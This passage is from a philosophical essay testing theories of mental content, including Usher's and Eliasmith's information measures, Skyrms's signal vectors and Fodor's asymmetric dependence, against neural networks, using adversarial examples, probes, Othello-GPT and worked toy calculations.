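To find out whether networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and altered each picture slightly so that a trained network put it in a different class. They then relabelled the picture with that class, so a picture that still looked like a dog to a person might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary ones with correct labels. The network got 63.3 per cent right when the new classes had been chosen at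 random. It still got 43.7 per cent right when they followed a fixed rule, such as changing all dogs to cats, even though the visible features then consistently matched the wrong class. Guessing would give 10 per cent, and normal training gave 95.3 per cent.

The new network must have learned something from the tiny alterations that also helps with ordinary pictures. If so, the altered picture of a dog contains a pattern that is associated with cats. A state that responds to the pattern might mean "cat" and be wrong, or it might represent the pattern itself and be right. On a theory where a state represents whatever it carries the most information about, the state will tend to represent the pattern, because it follows the pattern more closely than it follows cats. Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial examples as a "human" phenomenon because the network and the person rely on different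 features.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that faint traces of robust features could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the network's 88 per cent accuracy in the random-label experiment. They cannot explain the result with the fixed rule, where robust features would lead the network to the wrong answer. Buckner reports a different objection from Eric Wallace, that the new labels came from a network trained on correct labels and so could pass on what that network had learned. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this, but replied that the first network could have passed on only non-robust features.

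Other adversarial examples do not seem to involve any useful feature. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed examples that exploit quirks of one classifier and no property of the data. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tested for this by training four more copies of a network from different random starting points. If an altered picture also changes the copies' outputs, it probably contains a feature that all of them learned from the data. If the copies respond much as they did to the original picture, the example probably exploits a flaw specific to the attacked network.

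Crawford and colleagues found both kinds of adversarial example. When each pixel value could change by at most 3 steps on a scale of 255, about 40 per cent of the successful attacks moved the copies' outputs by less than a tenth of the normal difference between the two classes. With 8 steps, only 0.2 per cent did. They also made examples designed not to move the copies' outputs. A network trained on these with the new labels scored 11.3 per cent on ordinary pictures when the labels were chosen at random and 7.8 per cent when they followed the fixed rule, about as good as guessing. Flipping, cropping, slightly rotating or recolouring these examples returned about 86 per cent of them to their original class, whereas 95 per cent of ordinary adversarial examples kept the wrong class. The two kinds probably lie on a continuum, but for examples that barely move the copies' outputs, it is implausible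 that the network has detected a predictive property that people overlook.

Mutual information does not establish that a network is wrong when an altered picture of something else activates its "cat" state. If such pictures never occur among the inputs used to measure information, the state carries exactly as much information about whether the input is a cat as about whether it is a cat or a picture altered in this way. If they do occur and reliably activate the state, it carries more information about the disjunction. We call these cases errors because the disjunction is useful only for describing this one network.

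Buckner also raises the possibility that some non-robust features are artefacts, meaning systematic patterns that an instrument creates when it interacts with the world, such as lens flare. Another example is the Gibbs phenomenon. When we approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves, the sum overshoots wherever the signal jumps suddenly. The overshoot reliably shows where the jump is but gives the wrong value for the signal at that point. It might help someone measure the timing of a heartbeat, but using it to set the voltage of a pacemaker could be a serious mistake. A network's response to a non-robust feature could likewise be a good guide to one property and a bad guide to another.

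Buckner suggests detecting artefacts by applying many methods to the same data and checking whether the same feature keeps appearing. The copies in Crawford and colleagues' test differ only in their random starting points, so an artefact of the shared design or training method could pass it. Ilyas and colleagues provide some broader evidence, since their adversarial examples also fooled networks with other designs. A pattern may be real even if people cannot see it. Many animals have four kinds of colour receptor, while most people have three, and these animals can see differences in a bird's plumage that we miss.

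Buckner connects these questions to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about the word "grue". Something is grue if it is green before a certain time or blue after it. Every emerald examined before that time fits both "green" and "grue" equally well, so the examples alone cannot show which description to extend to new cases. Similarly, the horse unit's past firings fit more than one content, and whether its next firing at a cow is an error depends on which content we extend to that case.

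Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon argue in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) that some non-robust features respond to small patterns that look meaningless by themselves but accompany the larger patterns that robust features detect. Others respond to accidents of how the dataset was assembled. If a network labels something else a cat because it detects fragments of how cats usually look, its error is much like that of a person who mistakes a cow for a horse in the dark. If the feature instead responds to an accident of the dataset, "cat" seems a poor description of what it represents.

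One part of a network may be in error while another is not. If a picture of a dog is altered so that the network outputs "cat", a unit in an early layer could correctly register a fine pattern in the picture even though the output is false. We can call the output false because people trained the network to match labels that already meant something to them. Nobody labelled the early unit, so its content has to come from something other than labels.

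## Choosing among many correlates by strength of dependence

An unlabelled unit has many candidates for its content, because a state that depends on one property also depends on that property's causes and effects, and on whatever tends to occur with it. Artiga and Sebastián give the example of a light-sensitive cell in the eye. Its activity makes it more likely that photons are striking the retina, but also that the sun is out, that the person is awake and that the shops are open.

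Certain cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch next to a darker one, and neuroscientists traditionally describe them as edge detectors. As Baker and colleagues note, such a cell could represent an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects or a small element of a texture. If it responds equally to all three, its firing gives no reason to prefer one of these descriptions.

Text has the same problem. In picture captions such as "A dog chases the ball", most nouns follow an article ("a" or "the"). A language model unit that fires for most nouns in captions will therefore also fire for many words that follow an article, and probes for the two properties may both do well.

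Dropping Dretske's requirement of certainty allows misrepresentation but does not reduce the number of candidate contents. Sober, Shapiro and Roche (2018), in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, observe that misrepresentation is obviously possible if a belief's content only has to correlate positively with the belief. But many properties correlate positively with any given state, so several theories select the property with the strongest dependence as the content.

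### Usher's two comparisons

Marius Usher proposed one such theory in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001). On this view, a concept represents the class of objects most likely to have caused it, whatever actually caused it on a given occasion. Usher's measure applies to one state R and one property S:

i(R;S) = log₂ [P(R|S) / P(R)] = log₂ [P(S|R) / P(S)]

The mutual information of a whole pattern of activations is the average of this quantity over all pairs of states and properties. As Sebastián and Artiga show, the theory reduces to two inequalities, and R represents S if and only if both hold:

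- **Comparing properties.** P(R|S) > P(R|S′) for every other property S′. Of all the properties, S makes this state most probable.
- **Comparing states.** P(S|R) > P(S|R′) for every other state R′. Of all the states, R makes this property most probable.

The two comparisons can give different results. Suppose an image classifier has two units, and we record how often each one fires for 100 images of dogs, 100 of cats and 800 of other things.

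| | Dogs | Cats | Other images | Dogs as a share of firings | Cats as a share of firings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 90 | 80 | 16 | 48% | 43% |
| Unit 2 | 70 | 5 | 5 | 88% | 6% |

Both units fire more reliably for dogs than for anything else, but only unit 2 represents dogs because it is the better sign of a dog. Unit 1 is the better sign of a cat, but it cannot represent cats because it fires more reliably for dogs, so nothing in this example represents cats. The natural description of unit 1, "dog or cat", also fails because the unit fires for 85 per cent of dogs and cats taken together but 90 per cent of dogs alone. Robert Rupert's related theory, as Artiga and Sebastián describe it, involves comparing only properties, and the only candidates are natural kinds, such as species, so both units would represent dogs.

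Usher's theory allows a state to represent something even if the state is wrong most of the time. Suppose an animal's alarm state occurs 90 per cent of the time when a predator is near and 20 per cent of the time when none is, and that a predator is near 1 per cent of the time. Only about 4 per cent of the alarms are correct. The state can still represent predators, because it is more probable when a predator is near than when none is. In *Comment on Ryder’s SINBAD Neurosemantics*, Usher (2004) says that such cases are a problem only if one compares raw correlations instead of conditional probabilities.

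Comparing properties in this way also rules out the problematic disjunctions discussed earlier. The probability that a unit fires given "horse or cow at night" is a weighted average of its probabilities for horses and for cows at night, so it cannot exceed the higher of the two. The horse unit fires for 95 per cent of horses and 92 per cent of the combined class, so Usher's rule selects "horse", even though the unit carries more bits on average about the disjunction.

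However, the same arithmetic favours properties that are too narrow. If the unit fires for 99 per cent of horses in good light, "horse in good light" scores higher than "horse", and a single image that always makes the unit fire scores higher than both. So the theory needs a restricted list of candidates. Usher compares a kind only with the other kinds the network has learned, and Rupert's restriction to natural kinds has a similar effect. When researchers study a trained network, the list usually comes from their own labels, so the rule can select the best label on the list without showing that the right one is there.

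### Eliasmith's highest dependence under all conditions

Eliasmith (2000), in *How Neurons Mean*, holds that the content of a neuron's responses depends on the set of causes that has the "highest statistical dependence with the neural states under all stimulus conditions". Like Usher, he measures this dependence with mutual information. He also requires a transfer of energy from the cause to the neuron, because two events can be statistically dependent even when neither causes the other.

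Eliasmith distinguishes the content of a single response from its referent, which is the cause the response depends on most in the conditions at that moment. An error is a mismatch between the two. For example, the blowfly's H1 neuron depends most, across all conditions, on the speed of horizontal motion across the visual field. If an experimenter flashes several lights in quick succession to create an illusion of movement, the neuron responds as it would to a moving object. The flashes are the referent, but the content is still that something is moving at a certain speed, which is false. Similarly, when a cow at night triggers a unit that generally tracks horses, the cow is the referent and "horse" is the content.

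Eliasmith responds to the disjunction problem by arguing that a candidate such as "dog, or this cat in these conditions" mentions particular conditions, so we cannot measure the dependence between it and the neuron under all conditions. This would also rule out "cow at night". The argument requires separating conditions from the object's properties, and Eliasmith does this by appealing to physical variables such as distance and illumination, or leaves the distinction to the sciences. Text has no comparable list of variables. For example, a word's position after an article could be a property of the word or a condition in which it appears.

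Some confusions persist in all conditions. Eliasmith says that a person who cannot tell dogs from cats, and calls them all dogs, is wrong only by other people's standards. Likewise, a classifier that always confuses two species would be wrong only by the standards of the people who labelled its images.

### Skyrms's vector of probability changes

Usher and Eliasmith select a single winner. Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, measures the information in a signal by how far the signal changes probabilities, and his theory keeps the whole list of changes as the signal's content. For a signal M and possible states of the world S₁, S₂ and so on, the content is

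⟨log₂ [P(S₁|M) / P(S₁)], log₂ [P(S₂|M) / P(S₂)], …⟩

An entry is positive if the signal makes that state more probable, negative if it makes it less probable, and zero if it makes no difference. Birch's *Propositional content in signalling systems* illustrates this with vervet monkey alarm calls. Suppose an eagle, a leopard, a snake and no predator are equally probable at first, and a call changes their probabilities to 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The content of the call is then ⟨1.0, 0.26, −1.32, −1.32⟩.

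This gives content to a single activation. In the toy layer described earlier, an activation in region A raises the probability of a noun from 0.5 to 0.8 and lowers that of a verb from 0.5 to 0.2, so its content is ⟨0.68, −1.32⟩. Isaac (2018) argues in *The Semantics Latent in Shannon Information* that such a vector is everything the event conveys about the world and that it counts as a genuine kind of meaning.

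A list of numbers is neither true nor false, but Skyrms derives a proposition from it by removing every state whose probability falls to zero and joining the rest with "or". If a call rules out a snake and the absence of a predator, it means "eagle or leopard". Birch shows that such a proposition can never be false. The call would be false only if a monkey gave it in a state that it rules out, but then the probability of that state given the call would not have been zero. In the toy layer, region A rules out neither nouns nor verbs, so its proposition is "noun or verb", which is true of every word the layer receives.

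Birch's remedy is to use the information the signal would carry in the nearest stable arrangement where each state of the world has its own signal. In the toy layer, that arrangement puts all nouns in region A and all verbs in region B, so a verb in region A counts as an error. Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, object that the nearest arrangement may be far from actual usage. They describe a case where the remedy gives a signal the meaning "state 2" although the sender uses it only in state 3.

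Skyrms and Barrett prefer to take a signal's content from situations in which sender and receiver have the same interests. Some female fireflies imitate the mating flashes of another species and eat the males that approach. The flash means "ready to mate" because it indicates this when both sides benefit, so the predator's flash is false. This is harder to apply to the layers of a network, because training usually adjusts them all to reduce the same loss, so there are no opposed interests to set aside.

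### Mimics, intermediate causes and duplicates

Artiga and Sebastián argue that strength of dependence cannot determine content, using examples such as the dronefly, a harmless insect that looks like a honeybee. Suppose a predator's brain state occurs in 60 per cent of its encounters with each insect. The state then depends equally strongly on bees and droneflies, so on Usher's theory it cannot represent bees. If bees evolve to look less like typical bees, the state depends more strongly on droneflies and, on Usher's theory, represents them instead. But the predator leaves droneflies alone, and Artiga and Sebastián think this makes sense only if the state means something like "bee" or "dangerous animal".

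They also say that the theory makes content depend on how common things are, so that killing some bees could change what a state represents. This part of the objection is too strong, because the probability of the state given a bee does not depend on the number of bees. If the state occurs in 70 per cent of encounters with bees and 60 per cent of encounters with droneflies, it represents bees under the theory, even where only one insect in ten is a bee and nearly nine in ten occurrences of the state are mistakes. The objection succeeds when the mimic triggers the state at least as reliably as the original. Adversarial examples can be mimics of this kind, because an attacker can search for altered pictures that activate a network's "cat" state more reliably than ordinary cats do.

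Another objection is that the rule can select the wrong content. A state in the brain's face area depends on faces, but it probably depends more strongly on earlier brain states that respond to faces, and on things that merely look like faces. The rule would then select one of these instead of faces. The objection also applies to networks, because some pattern in the previous layer makes a given activation certain, whereas a noun in the text may only make it probable.

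Eliasmith anticipated a version of this objection, in which a person's "dog" state represents the photons coming from the dog. He replied that any particular photon is absorbed while the neurons go on firing, and that the dog is a simpler candidate than the set of all photons that ever bounced off it. The state also depends on barks, smells and the feel of fur, and the dog is their common source. A text-only language model has no other senses, but a state that responds to "dog", "poodle" and "hound" also depends on something the three words share.

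To exclude earlier brain states, Eliasmith adds that a state cannot refer to anything that the brain's own computations connect to it. Artiga and Sebastián object that many people define computation in terms of representation, which would make this rule circular. They add that the rule fails to exclude photons and face-like objects, and wrongly excludes cases where one brain state does represent another.

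Sebastián and Artiga use the last point to argue that the theory cannot distinguish a state that represents another state from one that is merely caused by it. Their example is a visual state for red moving objects, which the brain builds from a state for red and a state for motion. They argue that the motion state makes the combined state at least as probable as a red moving object does, so the theory implies that the combined state represents the motion state. The claim about probability seems doubtful, because most moving things are not red, so the motion state often occurs without the combined one. Their argument works better if the red and motion states are taken together, since the two would nearly always lead to the combined state.

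Selecting only the strongest dependence also rules out ambiguity and duplication. Two mixtures of light with different wavelengths can produce the same response in the eye, and we might want to say that the resulting brain state represents either. If one mixture triggers it slightly more often, the theory selects only that one. If a visual area and an auditory area both track the path of a moving object, only the better indicator can represent it. Networks also contain a great deal of duplication. Li and Subramani's probes could read a word's inflection at every depth, but choosing the best indicator would allow only one layer to represent it.

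Rupert suggested allowing a state to have several contents when their probabilities are roughly equal and well above the rest. Artiga and Sebastián reply that this proposal cannot distinguish ambiguity from regular error, since it would make the predator's state mean "bee or dronefly".

Artiga and Sebastián's last objection is that these theories specify which of several contents a state has without explaining why it has any content at all. Carrying information cannot be the reason, since nearly every state carries some. They suggest adding a notion of function, which could also explain why a state represents a distant cause when it depends more on a nearby one. But they acknowledge that it would then be unclear how much of the explanation still depended on information.

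### When the dataset changes

Changing the inputs can change a state's content on all three theories, even if the network stays the same. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017) note in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* that a signal's informational content depends only on the probabilities of the states of the world and the sender's rule for mapping those states to signals. In a network, the weights determine the rule and the dataset determines the probabilities. If nouns become nine times as common as verbs in the toy layer, the content of an activation in region A changes from ⟨0.68, −1.32⟩ to about ⟨0.11, −1.89⟩.

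On Usher's theory, a unit's content can switch from one property to another. Suppose the unit that fires for nouns in captions has the firing rates below. We run it first on captions and then on newspaper headlines, which mostly leave out articles.

| Word | Chance that the unit fires | Share of words in captions | Share of words in headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun after an article | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
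| Noun elsewhere | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| Other word after an article | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Any other word | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.49 |

In captions, the unit fires for 78 per cent of nouns and 64 per cent of words that follow an article, so "noun" is the stronger correlate. In headlines, it fires for 34 per cent of nouns and 75 per cent of words that follow an article, so "word after an article" is stronger. If "noun after an article" is also a candidate, it is the strongest of the three in both datasets, but a particular noun might trigger the unit even more reliably and be chosen instead.

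Eliasmith's phrase "under all stimulus conditions" is meant to prevent such switches, but a probability over all conditions still depends on how the conditions are weighted. Usher suggests a neutral context, in which the conditions that favour each candidate balance out. A researcher could create one for this unit with equal numbers of the four kinds of word. The unit would then fire for 60 per cent of nouns and 60 per cent of words after an article, so strength of dependence would not favour either candidate.

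A change in content is easier to accept when the system itself has changed. Usher discusses an experiment in which monkeys learned to tell cats from dogs and then had to attend to other features of the animals. By his account, some neurons that had responded to cats came to respond to animals with long legs, and he says their content changed accordingly. One could say the same of a network after further training. The caption unit, by contrast, computes what it did before, and only the researcher's choice of text has changed.

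Isaac accepts that content is relative to a stable set of probabilities, and suggests that changes in those probabilities could help explain error. For example, we could use captions to fix the unit's content and count some of its responses to headlines as mistakes. We would need a reason to give captions priority, such as that the network learned from them.

### Many contents for one state

Another response is pluralism, which holds that a state has many contents and that the purpose of an explanation determines which one matters. The visual cell can represent an edge for a researcher who studies how the brain filters images, and an object boundary for one who studies how an animal separates a branch from the leaves behind it.

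Shea and colleagues distinguish two kinds of content that explain different things. Informational content consists of the probabilities of the states of the world given the signal. Functional content consists of the states in which acting on the signal benefits both sender and receiver, which helps to keep the signal in use. If most of the monkeys' snake calls are false alarms, the probability of a snake given a call may be quite low. The call's functional content can still be "snake", because the calls that save monkeys from snakes keep the practice going.

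Pluralism suits Skyrms's vector, which has an entry for every state of the world, and it means we need not choose between "noun" and "word after an article" when both descriptions are useful. It is less helpful with error. Suppose a researcher's purpose alone determined the content of BERT's state for "waltzes". One researcher could say that the state meant "verb" and was wrong, while another could choose a property that the word has and say that there was no mistake. Both would still have to explain why BERT rejected a grammatical sentence. A pluralist could reply that the purpose determines only which behaviour to explain. To explain the rejection, we would then need to know whether the state affected BERT's later layers as states for verbs normally do.

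## Fodor's asymmetric dependence tested on a network

In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor proposed sorting a state's causes by which depend on the others, rather than by how strongly each correlates with the state. He revised the idea in *A Theory of Content* (1990). A fox in bad light triggers a person's "dog" state only because dogs trigger it. Dogs would still trigger the state if the person learned to recognise foxes, so dogs are the basic cause and the state means "dog".

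### The three clauses

Fodor started from the simple causal theory described earlier, which *Naturalizing Content* puts in terms of laws, and added two conditions. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, a state means X if:

1. It is a law that Xs cause the state.
2. If other things, Ys, actually cause the state as Ys, their doing so depends on Xs causing it, and not the other way round.
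3. This dependence holds at a time. If Xs stopped causing the state now, Ys would stop at the same moment.

These laws allow exceptions, as the laws of geology do. Hilary Putnam's lecture *A Theory of Reference* takes "cats cause 'cat' tokenings" to mean roughly that cats often make people use the word. The horse unit described earlier can therefore satisfy the first clause even though it does not activate for some horses. Fodor offered the clauses only as sufficient conditions for meaning, so a state that fails them might still get its content in another way.

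Suppose that cows at night trigger the horse unit only because they look like horses in the dark. If horses stopped triggering it, cows at night would stop too, but if the network learned to recognise cows in the dark, horses would still trigger it. The unit then means "horse", and it is wrong when it fires for a cow. It does not mean "horse or cow at night", because the link from that mixed class to the unit depends on the link from horses. Without the horse link, nothing in the class would trigger the unit, but the horse link would remain if cows stopped triggering it. The notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry add that Fodor gave different explanations of this step in 1987 and 1990.

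Asymmetric dependence is not a matter of frequency, so the unit's response to a cow can be a mistake even if cows trigger it every time. The theory may also let us distinguish a mistaken unit from a polysemantic one, which firing rates could not do. If the unit reads from two separate detectors, one for horses and one for cows at night, neither animal's link to the unit depends on the other's. In that case, as *Covariance II* explains, Fodor's theory gives the state a disjunctive content.

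The clause about time deals with a counterexample from Pavlov's dogs. A dog salivates at a bell only because food made it salivate first, yet salivation does not mean "food" the way a thought does. Fodor answered that the bell's effect grew out of the food's effect but does not continue to depend on it.

### Breaking a law in a trained network

Putnam observes in *A Theory of Reference* that nobody in ordinary life says "if cats didn't cause 'cat' tokenings", and says he would ask anyone who did what situation they had in mind. Fodor cannot give the obvious answer, that the word refers to something else in that situation, because he is trying to explain reference. For a network, we can at least describe the situation exactly, by altering the inputs or the weights and calculating what the unit would do.

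Suppose the horse unit adds up the outputs of two earlier detectors, one for horse-like outlines and one for manes:

unit = 1.0 × outline + 0.5 × mane

It fires when the total is above 0.9. A horse scores 1 on both detectors. A cow at night scores 1 for outline, because the dark hides its horns, and 0 for mane. A cow by day scores 0 on both.

| Change | Horse | Cow at night |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 (fires) | 1.0 (fires) |
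| Horses look so different that neither detector responds | 0 | 1.0 (fires) |
| Cows' horns glow in the dark, so the outline detector no longer responds | 1.5 (fires) | 0 |
| We remove the outline detector | 0.5 | 0 |

Changing how horses look breaks the lawful link between horses and the unit's firing, and it satisfies Fodor's clause about time because the weights stay the same. Leaving horses out of the test images would not break the link, since the unit would still fire if it received an image of one. After the change in appearance, cows at night still trigger the unit, so their link to it does not depend on the horse link as Fodor requires.

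Removing the outline detector also takes effect at once, and stops both horses and cows from triggering the unit. This fits the claim that cows would not trigger the unit if horses did not, but it fits the reverse claim equally well, so the dependence is mutual. We get Fodor's asymmetry only if we break the horse link by removing the detector and the cow link by making the horns glow.

Cummins raises this objection in *Covariance II*, using the example of mice and shrews that look like them. A defender could stipulate a different rule for each link, and Cummins admits he has no decisive answer to that. But this would at best produce a definition that gives the right verdicts. It is hard to believe that a state means "mouse" because of one fact about what would happen if a mouse-like appearance lost its effect and another about what would happen if shrews stopped looking like mice.

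Retraining the network without horses conflicts with the clause about time. If nothing in the retrained network responds to cows at night, that shows the original network learned to respond to them by way of horses, much as the dog learned to respond to the bell. The retrained network may also have no unit that corresponds to the original unit. Cummins describes a case where learning makes the links depend on each other. A child in a tribe that needs mice for a potion learns to catch them by practising on shrews, because mice are rare. Shrews would not trigger her state if the tribe did not need mice, and mice would not trigger it if she had not practised on shrews. Fodor replied that only her present dispositions count. Cummins finds this ad hoc, but it is easy to apply to a network, because two networks with the same weights respond identically whatever their training.

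We could apply the same rule to both links by finding the smallest change to the weights that breaks each one. Philosophers similarly consider the closest possible world in which something is false. In the example, the smallest change that stops horses from triggering the unit takes 0.3 off each weight. A cow at night then scores 0.7, so it no longer triggers the unit either. The smallest change that stops cows takes 0.1 off the outline weight, and horses still score 1.4, so they still trigger it. This rule yields the asymmetry without using the network's history, since it only compares two networks with fixed weights.

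The same rule also favours exaggerated inputs. A caricature with a huge mane might score 1 for outline and 2 for mane, for a total of 2.0. The smallest change that stops the caricature from triggering the unit leaves a horse at 0.84, which is too low to fire. The smallest change that stops horses from triggering it leaves the caricature at 1.1, which is still high enough. So the horse link depends on the caricature link and not the reverse, and the unit cannot mean "horse".

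Which change is smallest also depends on how the network scales its numbers. If we divide the outline detector's output by ten and multiply its weight by ten, the unit's value stays the same for every image. But the smallest change that stops horses from triggering the unit is now almost entirely a change to the mane weight. After that change, the unit's value for a cow at night is 0.99, so the cow still triggers it and the asymmetry is gone. Putnam raises a similar worry about people in his lecture. The closest world in which pictures of cats do not prompt the word "cat" may be one where most people do not know what cats look like, so cats would not prompt it there either.

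Critics have also asked what could produce asymmetric dependence. Saying that foxes trigger the "dog" state because we associate foxes with dogs is circular, because it relies on what the states mean, which the dependence was supposed to explain. Manfredi and Summerfield argue more generally that Fodor's conditions cannot be both sufficient and free of assumptions about meaning. A network avoids this circularity, because a shared detector explains why cows trigger the horse unit without any mention of meaning. However, a shared detector by itself makes the dependence symmetric.

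### Pixel patterns and tokens

Horses affect a unit in an image classifier only through patterns of pixels. If those patterns stopped triggering the unit, horses would stop triggering it as well. If horses changed their appearance, the old patterns would still trigger it. The link from horses therefore depends on the link from the patterns, but not vice versa, so on Fodor's theory the unit means a pattern of pixels. This objection was originally about sensory projections, such as the image of a dog on the retina.

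A defender of Fodor can point out that horses produce many patterns, and that the horse link would survive the loss of any one of them. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this reply may leave the theory without a basic link. Breaking the link from one view of a dog leaves the link from dogs intact, while changing how dogs look and sound breaks the link from dogs but leaves the links from particular views and sounds intact. If no link is basic, the theory's clauses assign no content.

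The defender might add that people can recognise a horse in endless ways, including from hoofprints or from what somebody says, so no complete list of patterns could take the place of horses. This is plausible for people but not for an image classifier. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with 256 levels for each colour, can take about 10⁷³⁹⁸ forms, and the weights determine which of them trigger the unit, so the list is complete, though enormous. The defender would then have to say that being on such a list is not the kind of property that appears in laws. *Fodor on causes of mentalese symbols* (2012) finds a difficulty here too, in the theory's assumption about which properties do the causing.

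In *Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections*, Adams and Aizawa (1997) dispute both of Fodor's own reasons for denying that a symbol's content is stimulation at the senses. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor*, he later said that the connection between a symbol and dogs matters, and that how it works is mere "engineering". If we already know that the symbol is connected to dogs in the right way, this would explain why the steps in between are not part of its content. But it does not help show that a unit in a network is connected in that way to horses rather than to patterns of pixels.

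In a language model, tokens, the words or pieces of words it receives, take the place of sensory projections. If people began to call cows "horses" tomorrow, a frozen model would respond to the word "horses" as it did before. This is a problem for Fodor because of the direction of the dependence, not because the model's connection to the world is indirect. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that text connects models to the world through its human authors, and that people also learn about quarks and ancient cities through books.

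Othello-GPT is a small language model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2024) reports that probes could classify each square as black, white or blank from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. The board is more distant from the activations than the moves are, but it looks like an attractive candidate for their content, because many sequences of moves leave the same square black and what they have in common is easiest to describe by mentioning the board. Yet the link from the board still depends on the links from the sequences, since the frozen model would respond to the same sequences in the same way if the rules of Othello changed.

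### Vectors added to an activation

An electrode in the right place could trigger a person's "dog" state whether or not dogs could trigger it. The electrode's link to the state would not depend on the link from dogs, which violates the dependence clause. If experimenters can trigger nearly every brain state this way, the theory applies to almost none of them.

In a network, researchers routinely set activations directly. If a layer's activation is h and a researcher wants h*, adding the vector h* − h produces h* exactly, whatever the input. Any activation can therefore be caused by an intervention rather than by horses, nouns or anything else in the input.

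Goldstein and Levinstein describe such an edit in a simplified version of Othello-GPT, where the first number in an activation is 1 for a black square, 0 for a blank one and −1 for a white one. The researcher enters moves that make the square black, changes the 1 to −1 and checks whether the model's output changes to match. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that edits of this kind did affect the real model's behaviour. By Fodor's clauses, the "white" state does not mean "white", because the edit produces it independently of any white square. On this account the edited model has made no mistake, although it would be natural to say that it misrepresents the square as white.

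The dependence clause covers only actual causes of the state, so a defender could ignore edits that nobody has made. But then the state would lose its content when a researcher makes such an edit, which is an odd result. A better reply is to count only causes that act through the normal input. Those causes may be hard to identify in a brain without using psychological terms, but a network has a definite input layer, so the restriction is clear and does not presuppose meaning.

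The restriction still admits adversarial examples, because they arrive through the input. Some exploit a flaw specific to one network. A change that stopped cats from triggering the "cat" state might leave that flaw in place, in which case the clause would fail again. Fodor could deny that any law connects these images to the state, but an attacker can produce them reliably.

### Properties that coincide

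Jadeite and nephrite are different minerals, but people once could not tell them apart and called both "jade". Anything that stopped jadeite from triggering a person's "jade" state would have stopped nephrite too, and vice versa, so by Fodor's clauses the state could mean neither mineral. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it could not mean jade either, because the link from jade would break if the link from either mineral broke.

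Two species of bird that look alike at a classifier's resolution raise the same problem. Other coincidences exist only in the dataset. If every picture of a horse has the photographer's name in one corner, the unit carries exactly the same information about the name as about the horse. But a researcher can separate the two by erasing the name from a horse picture or pasting it onto a picture of a car. Fodor's reliance on laws is an advantage here, because a law also covers how the unit would respond to pictures that are not in the dataset.

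Sometimes neither property turns out to be basic when the two are separated. The caption unit discussed earlier fires equally often for nouns without an article and for non-nouns that follow an article. If separate detectors for nouns and for articles produce these responses, removing either detector leaves the other link in place. Neither link then depends on the other, so the theory gives no basis for choosing between "noun" and "word after an article" as what the unit represents.

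No experiment can separate properties that necessarily occur together. In a comment on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, the philosopher Frances Egan argues that relations like Fodor's relate a mental state equally to cows, "cow stages" (brief slices of a cow's life) and undetached parts of cows. Similarly, any image of a horse is also an image of a horse stage, so no change to the images or the network's weights could favour one over the other.

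### Running the theory as an experiment

A researcher could run a limited version of the test on the horse unit. They would make the smallest change to the earlier layers that lowers the unit's firing rate for images of horses to its rate for unrelated images, then measure its rate for images of cows at night. Starting again from the original network, they would lower the rate for cows at night in the same way and measure the rate for horses.

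If cows at night trigger the unit only because horses do, the rate at which they trigger it should fall sharply in the first test, while the rate for horses should hardly change in the second. If neither rate falls much, the unit probably has separate routes for the two animals and is polysemantic. If both fall sharply, the network has no way of its own to treat the two animals differently, at least in this unit.

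An asymmetric dependence test would be useful even to someone who rejects Fodor's account of meaning, since it would show whether two triggers activate a unit through the same pathway in the network. It would not establish what the unit means, because the researcher has to choose which candidate meanings to compare and how to measure the size of a change. The researcher also has to exclude pixel patterns from the candidates, since the test would otherwise select them as the unit's meaning.

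No published work appears to test asymmetric dependence on a neural network. Goldstein and Levinstein apply conditions they call Fodorian, but these require that a state affect the system's behaviour and that the system's reasoning follow familiar patterns. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2022) uses a simple visual task to test models against Fodor's 1998 theory of concepts, which concerns how concepts combine. Landau and Keren bring Fodor's disjunction problem to machine learning, but instead of his solution they turn to theories that base a state's content on its function.

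## Fixing content by training history and function

A heart is for pumping blood even when it fails to do so. Teleological theories of content apply this idea to internal states, adding to the correlation between a state and the world a standard for what the state is supposed to indicate. This standard usually comes from the system's history, either how it learned or what evolution preserved the state for. A neural network's history is mostly its training, which developers can record in full.

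### The learning period

Dretske proposed an early version of this approach in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. While a child learns what a dog is, a teacher makes sure the child sees dogs in good light and does not confuse them with foxes or stuffed toys. The information that the child's internal state carries during this period becomes its content. After training, a fox in bad light can trigger the same state, and the child is then mistaken.

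Machine learning similarly separates training from testing. Developers fit a network's weights on a training set, freeze them and count errors on new inputs. On Dretske's proposal, a unit that came to indicate horses in training would be wrong when a cow in the test set triggered it. However, networks usually make some errors on their training data too. A unit that fired for some cows throughout training never carried the information "horse" with certainty, so those firings do not qualify as mistakes under the proposal.

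Fodor objected in 1984 that nothing marks the end of learning, since children mix correct and incorrect uses of a word for a long time. This is less of a problem for a network, because we can date the last change to its weights. But developers often resume training for a new purpose, so a network can have several learning periods.

Fodor's other objection is that the same fox would have triggered the state if the child had seen it just before the training ended. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, we could therefore just as well say that the child learned "dog or fox". We can check a network's earlier response if the developers saved a copy of its weights shortly before training ended. If a picture of a fox activates the finished network's "dog" unit, it will probably activate the unit in the saved copy too, because the last few updates usually change little.

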